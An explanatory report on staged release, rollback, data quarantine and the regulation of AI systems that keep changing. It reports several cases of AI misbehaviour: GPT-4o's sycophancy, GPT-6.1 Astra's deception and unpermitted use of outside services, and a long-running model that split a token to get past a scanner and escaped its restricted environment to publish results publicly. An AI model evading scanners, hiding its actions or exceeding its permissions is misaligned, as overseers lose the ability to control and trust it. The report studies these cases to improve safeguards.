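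OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated the result. This update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

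The same thing could happen to the shop even if its most reliable check doesn't change. Suppose half of the assistant's reward comes from the payment record, which scores an honest reply 1 and a false promise of a refund 0. The other half comes from ratings, where the false promise scores 0.6 higher. The honest reply earns more overall, because it leads by 0.5 on the payment record and trails by 0.3 on ratings. The team then adds a third signal, whether the customer leaves without asking for an employee, and the false promise scores 0.6 higher on that too. If each signal now counts for a third, the honest reply leads by only 0.33 on the payment record and trails by 0.40 on the other two combined, so the false promise earns more.

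OpenAI's review included automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. Experts also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old one.

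The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

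| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the release |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and, late that night, changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's quick remedy was to change the system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt may also have contributed to the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

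OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test had the same weakness. It measured thumbs-up ratings, user preferences and usage patterns, and training had already rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. In the review, only the expert testers noticed the problem, and they could not quantify it.

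This case doesn't show that testers' instincts should always decide whether an update is released, because OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about half of all candidates, their unease about this one was weak evidence. A team can check how reliable its testers' instincts are by having each tester write down a verdict before seeing any test results, then comparing the verdicts with what happens after release. The comparison should include candidates released despite objections, because those show how often the objections were mistaken.

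Reviewers also need a way to test vague concerns. If someone says the shop's candidate seems too eager to please, a colleague can write 50 requests from customers who wrongly believe the shop owes them money. By the next day, the team could know whether the candidate agrees with these customers more often than the current version does.

### Blocking a release because of behaviour

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only indirectly and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had released the withdrawn update without much notice because it expected the effect to be small.

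In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance on the model and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, where higher is better. A rise was likely because the October update had targeted these areas, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

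By September 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even before the company's own staff used it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) on GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly concealed what it had and had not done during tasks, and acted through outside services without permission.

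In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. Seventeen months later, deception was one reason OpenAI stopped a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that the company's practice has changed, but Astra had failed on behaviour that OpenAI regarded as unsafe. The harder part of the promise remains untested. With GPT-4o, the company had only a few testers' discomfort to weigh against users' approval, and another case like that would be a better test of the new rules.

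### Staged release and stopping rules

A staged release limits the number of people who meet a fault that the tests and reviewers missed. The formula for rare harms in tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a stage misses one. For the support assistant, with each stage lasting a week:

| Share of traffic | Conversations | Chance of missing a harm that strikes once in 1,000 | Chance of missing a harm that strikes once in 10,000 |
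|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50% | 25,000 | Practically zero | 8% |
| 100% | 50,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

A week with no detected harm at 1% of traffic is therefore weak evidence that rare harms are absent. At 10% of traffic, a 1-in-1,000 harm has a 0.7% chance of going undetected if the team's checks catch every case, but an 8% chance if they catch only half.

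The 1% stage is still worth having because it exposes common faults before they affect many customers. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 50 has about a 76% chance of appearing among the first day's 71 conversations, where it would typically affect one or two customers. At 10% of traffic, it would affect about 14 on the first day.

The team should choose customers at random and keep each one on the same version throughout the stage. It should also compare the candidate with the current version over the same days, because a delivery strike would raise complaints about both. Volunteers and selected clients are useful for finding problems, but their results may not apply to everyone else. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. This order limits early exposure, but the first organisations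 are unlikely to be representative of later users.

Before the stage begins, the team writes down the results that will end it:

- One confirmed leak of a customer's data triggers a rollback.
- The candidate goes back to the engineers if a running test shows that its failure rate is above 12%. The betting test suits this, and at a true rate of 20% it typically needs less than two days at 1% of traffic.
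- The share of customers stops growing if the assistant starts to promise refunds, ask questions or hand over conversations noticeably more or less often. It stays there until someone has read a sample.
- Missing data also keep the share where it is.

Nobody should loosen these rules while the stage is running, when people are most tempted to explain away a bad result. At least one rule should use results from the held-out audits, because the GPT-4o update would probably have passed every stage if thumbs-up ratings had been the only measure.

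Auditing all 500 conversations in the 1% stage costs the shop about $1,700. If the candidate's true failure rate has risen from 10% to 13.5%, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 10% of traffic, a full audit would cost almost as much as retraining, so specialists audit a random sample while software searches every conversation for leaks. Complaints arrive too late for the team to rely on them alone, since only 60% of failures lead to a second contact within seven days. After the 10% stage, a person reads the results and decides whether to continue.

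OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release of this kind inside the company. The model could work on one problem for a very long time, and employees using it saw some unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. In one case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then got past the scanner by splitting the token into two disguised pieces and putting them back together later.

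OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

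This is a sensible order for returning a withdrawn system to use, but a team deciding whether to restore access should have someone outside the project rate the severity of the remaining failures. One action that OpenAI rated as low severity was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

### What a rollback must restore

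The weights are only part of what a rollback has to restore:

| Part | What to restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The stored files from the same release | An adapter runs on weights it was not trained with |
| Prompts and skill files | The text from the same release | An emergency instruction written for the faulty version distorts the old one |
| Stored notes | A copy made just before the release, plus later notes that staff have checked | The faulty version's false lessons survive |
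| Tools, settings and search index | Versions that work with the old model | The old model calls a tool that no longer accepts its requests |
| Reward code and graders | The code and weights from before the fault | The next training run produces the same fault again |

For each release, the team should keep a list of these parts with their fingerprints. The team also needs a copy of the files themselves, because a supplier may withdraw an old model or change a tool.

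Official documents are an exception and should stay current during a rollback. If the shop shortened its returns period after the earlier release, restoring that release's help articles would bring back the wrong answer. The team should run the 300 stored requests on the earlier release combined with the current policies. Notes need similar care, because restoring old ones could erase a request a customer made while the faulty version was running, such as one for large-print invoices.

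A faster rollback also reduces losses. If the failure rate doubles to 20%, extra failures cost the shop about $2,900 a day, so a rollback that takes 24 hours, as OpenAI's did, would cost about $2,900, compared with about $20 for one that takes ten minutes. Keeping the previous version loaded on spare servers makes the quick rollback possible, at a cost that depends on the size of the model.

Rolling back a model can't undo what it has already done. Customers may have thrown away a receipt because the assistant promised a refund, and people who saw an address it revealed still know it. OpenAI saw a small example of this with its long-running model, which was told to post some research results only to the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on a public website for code. OpenAI quickly closed the post,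 but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

The shop therefore needs a list of affected customers as well as a working old version of the system. An employee can then check each promise against the order record, contact the customer and decide whether to honour the promise.

### Rehearsing a rollback

A written rollback plan may depend on a deleted file or on a password that only one person knows. The shop can find out with a rehearsal on a copy of the system:

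1. Install the current version and feed it recorded conversations until it has written some new notes.
2. Announce an invented fault without warning, and start a clock.
3. Give the written instructions to an engineer who did not build the release. That engineer stops learning, restores the earlier version and reports when the work is finished.
4. Compare every part with the fingerprints on the release list. Run the stored requests and check that the success rate is within the old version's normal range.
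5. Open some conversations that were in progress, and check that customers would not lose their place or receive a second refund.
6. Try to start a training run on the faulty version's data. The system should refuse.
7. Record the total time, correct the instructions and repeat any step that failed.

The team should rehearse a rollback on a copy of the system before each release that changes the weights and after any major change to the servers. Once the rehearsal succeeds, the team can return 1% of real customers to the previous version on a quiet weekday. A copy rarely has the same load as the real system, and OpenAI's concern for stability suggests that moving many users is difficult in itself.

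### Quarantining the faulty version's data

A faulty version adds data to the logs that looks like ordinary feedback. If it promised refunds that never arrived, users will have given many of those conversations a thumbs-up. Training on them would bring the fault back after a successful rollback.

The shop can rule that nothing the faulty version produced while customers were using it may be used for training, shared notes or grader calibration. This includes its conversations, their ratings and any examples that another model wrote from them. The period starts when the version reached its first customer, because the alarm may have come days later, and ends when the last customer left it. If a new candidate has already trained on any of this material, the team discards the candidate.

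Every record must carry the number of the version that produced it. If a fault appears at the 1% stage, the team can then set aside only the 500 conversations from the faulty version, instead of all 50,000 from that week.

The quarantine should also cover later ratings from affected customers. If the faulty version promised a customer a 60-day return, that customer may give the restored version a thumbs-down for correctly refusing it. Training on such ratings would make the assistant too generous. The team can exclude those customers' ratings for 30 days, or until an employee has settled the case.

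Conversations can leave quarantine once the team knows the cause of the fault and has checked each conversation's result against the order records. Someone who did not work on the faulty release then examines a random sample of 300 from the conversations the team wants to use as lessons. If the sample contains a single failure, the team uses none of the batch as lessons. After removing personal details, the team can still add the failed conversations to the next candidate's gate as test cases.

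## What the law requires of systems that keep changing

Software that diagnoses patients or ranks job applicants must by law be assessed before it is sold. A large enough update can make that assessment out of date, so the company may need more than its own staff's approval to release it. But a full reassessment after every retraining would discourage companies from improving their products. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that in Europe the paperwork and cost already lead many manufacturers to sell medical devices with models that never change.

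US and EU law have similar rules for planned changes. Before the first sale, the company can describe the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The original assessment covers this description, and later changes that stay within it don't need a new one.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The main advice on writing one is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts:

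1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. For each, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

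The protocol has four parts of its own:

| Stage | What the manufacturer decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Data | Which patients the data will come from, how experts will establish the right answers, and how to keep test cases away from developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model can change, and what triggers retraining |
| Evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks, with comparisons against both the original device and the latest version |
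| Release | How to install the update, inform users, monitor results and, where applicable, return to an earlier version |

Comparing each update with the original device helps to prevent bio-creep. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer can repeat the tests only if the failure was unrelated to the plan.

Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), and the guidance itself is not binding. But a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can have the device seized.

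### Retraining a patient monitor

In one of the guidance's invented examples, intensive-care software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the plan requires sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

The example uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. The new version misses 22 that the original detected but detects 18 that the original missed, so its sensitivity is 89.6%. By the non-inferiority test used earlier for the shop's assistant, the true loss is unlikely to be more than about 1.4 points. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer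 can release the update without asking the FDA. It then changes the label, informs users and keeps a record.

Now suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this improvement, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

In another example from the guidance, software that examines skin lesions can be extended to new smartphones if the plan specifies the minimum camera quality. Supporting a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or releasing a version for patients instead of clinicians, would require a new submission. Even a planned change requires a new submission if the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, for instance because it has to establish the right answers in a different way. Changes to the plan itself generally require one too.

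The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, including those for devices that adapt continuously in use. It regards these plans as more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software can change, and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency first.

### How many devices use a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (May 2026) reported on newer research that also found that most manufacturers do not use them. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, a report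 by the vendor IntuitionLabs. The share with plans is probably lower across the whole list than among the 2024 devices, because many entries predate the 2022 law.

For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also could not perform worse than the previous version by more than an allowed margin in any subgroup of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

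Fibresolve has one task with a checkable answer. A device that writes free text is harder to test, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Developers of such a device might use another language model to judge its answers and choose between updates. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the guidance on plans sets no accuracy standard for these judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but does not specify the evidence needed for an update that a judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, and Kongsilp's experiments with faulty judges support that caution.

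### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems for hiring, education or law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under amendments agreed in May 2026, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, according to the European Commission. The agreement still awaited formal adoption in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank.

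The European Commission says that updating a system that is not high-risk has, in principle, no legal consequences. The shop's support assistant is one such system. The shop has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, but it does not need a new assessment when it retrains the model. If the shop began using the assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would become high-risk and the shop would take on the provider's legal duties.

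Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs another assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

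CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system for promotions, and adds attendance records and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated it |
| The retailer retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
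| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, although no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | It depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

A provider can reduce this uncertainty by describing more changes in the first assessment, but it then has to do more work before the first sale.

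The exception also assumes that a provider can determine in advance how learning will change a system. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they don't expect one soon.

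This objection is weaker if the provider freezes and tests each version before release. The manufacturer of the patient monitor commits to a test and discards any version that fails, rather than predicting what retraining will do. CERRE interprets the EU exception in a compatible way, as covering changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The objection remains strong for a system that changes after every interaction.

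Under the proposed reform, Europe's medical device law may also include change control plans. But these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and manufacturers often can't anticipate changes to innovative products.

### Feedback loops

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 also requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

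Suppose a hiring system shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another that is equally well qualified. If the vendor retrains it with shortlisted applicants as examples of success and the rest as failures, the next version will learn the ten-point gap as if it reflected ability. Training on later job performance solves only part of the problem, because rejected applicants have no performance record. The employer could also interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants and add those results to the training data.

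This duty applies even if the provider planned the retraining and Article 43(4) exempts it from a new assessment. It therefore covers a danger that reviewing each update separately could miss.

### CERRE's criticisms and proposals

CERRE's main complaint is that the Act leaves too much room for interpretation. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules. However, Daniel Schnurr, who wrote the paper, is solely responsible for its conclusions.

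The Act compares a changed system with the version that passed the assessment, but a general-purpose assistant usually has no such version because nobody assessed it for a particular purpose. If a company's staff gradually start using one to summarise and compare CVs, it is unclear when it becomes a high-risk hiring system. An AI agent might even start working in a high-risk area without anyone deciding to use it there.

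Updating one system can also cause harm by affecting how another works. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sounds its alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated as high-risk. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within that system's change control plan. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss more emergencies even though nobody has changed it.

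The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In a staged release, giving a new version of a hiring system to 1% of applicants could count as either testing or releasing it. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include registration and informed consent, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

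CERRE makes six recommendations for the EU's official guidance:

- Give criteria and examples of changes that do and do not affect compliance.
- Explain when a wider use becomes a new purpose.
- Clarify how the rules apply to general-purpose assistants and agents.
- Define the boundary between testing and release.
- Specify what the companies that build, modify and use a system must tell each other.
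- Align the definitions in different EU laws, and coordinate enforcement between countries.

CERRE wants routine updates to remain exempt, but suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. This is probably its most useful proposal, because updates that each stay within a limit can still add up to a large change, as in the example of late returns. CERRE acknowledges that the check would add to compliance costs.

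### When a changed general-purpose model counts as new

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A company that modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result as a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the main indicator. The company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

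Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each token takes the same amount of computing in training and fine-tuning. The shop would reach the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. At about 2,000 tokens per conversation, it collects 100 million tokens a week, so it would need about 960 years to reach the threshold by training once on every conversation. Yet Cao and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests could rise substantially within 200 training steps. The amount of computing used may help identify companies that have almost built a new model, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

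Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose measuring behaviour directly. One method scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the absolute differences. If the scores go from 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5 to 4.2, 3.5, 2.7 and 4.5, the distance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Successive changes in the same direction accumulate, so a regulator that always measured from the original would notice gradual drift.

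The other method compares answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65% of questions. If these two agree on 90%, their similarity is

(0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated models would reach. The full method also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

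The study prefers the first method because general-purpose models have many uses and the second method depends more on the choice of questions. But the first method would show no change if a model kept all its abilities and stopped refusing harmful requests, which could happen. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies, but leave that for later work. Their proposal is advice to the Commission, not law, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

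They do not count a chatbot's stored memories as a change to the model, because memories change only its input, but they accept that memories may change the wider system. A rule that applied only to models would therefore not cover harm from false memories.

Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have further duties. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety report on each model. They must update the report if they have reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If this is because they deliberately changed the model, they must update the report before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

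### Learning that happens after release

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that many AI rules are written for a finished product. Under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the computing power used in training helps determine which models face stricter rules. That figure becomes less informative if a model can gain abilities while in use. An audit before release could also miss a dangerous skill that the model later learns in a university laboratory. If each user's copy learns separately, there may eventually be as many models as users.

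Liability also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may be the least able to detect the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model. For the same reason, rules that focus on a developer's general conduct instead of its products could fail to cover later changes to the model.

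Regulators could respond by monitoring models continuously, inspecting individual copies or restricting how developers let models learn. Monitoring each person's copy would threaten privacy. Wilf-Townsend presents all this as speculative, because no general-purpose model had yet learned from everyday use in this way.

The argument is strongest for copies that learn separately. Cursor, by contrast, kept control of Tab and released it as fixed versions, so a regulator could have asked for records and tests of each version. The EU's rules also continue after release and include monitoring of high-risk systems and updates to safety reports.

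### An open-ended assistant updated several times a day

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers any kind of request, and releases a new version every five hours. The existing rules and proposals would cover it to very different degrees:

| Rule or proposal | Could it cover the assistant? |
|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Only a narrow medical function with a fixed purpose and checkable answers |
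| Article 43(4) exception | Only in a defined high-risk use, with limits set in advance |
| Article 15 on feedback loops | Only in a high-risk use |
| Computing threshold for modifiers | Hardly ever, because each update is too small |
| Joint Research Centre's measures | In principle, but there is no legal threshold and the preferred method misses lost refusals |
| Updated safety reports | Yes, if the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk |

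Even for a narrow medical function, the evidence would be hard to collect. The shop's one-point test needed about 2,500 marked requests. If a device had a new version every five hours and each version needed a test of that size, it would take about 12,000 newly labelled cases a day to avoid reusing tests.

The duty to update safety reports best fits systems that keep changing, because it depends on the model's risks rather than on a single intended purpose. Its weakness is that the developer judges whether a change undermines the report. With about 34 releases a week, the developer could consider each one too small to matter. Regulators could add CERRE's periodic check on accumulated changes and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's rule that too much drift triggers a new evaluation. The developer could then release small updates between assessments.

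That would work only while the company controls a single shared model. If every user's copy learned separately, limiting how the copies can learn would be more practical than assessing each one.
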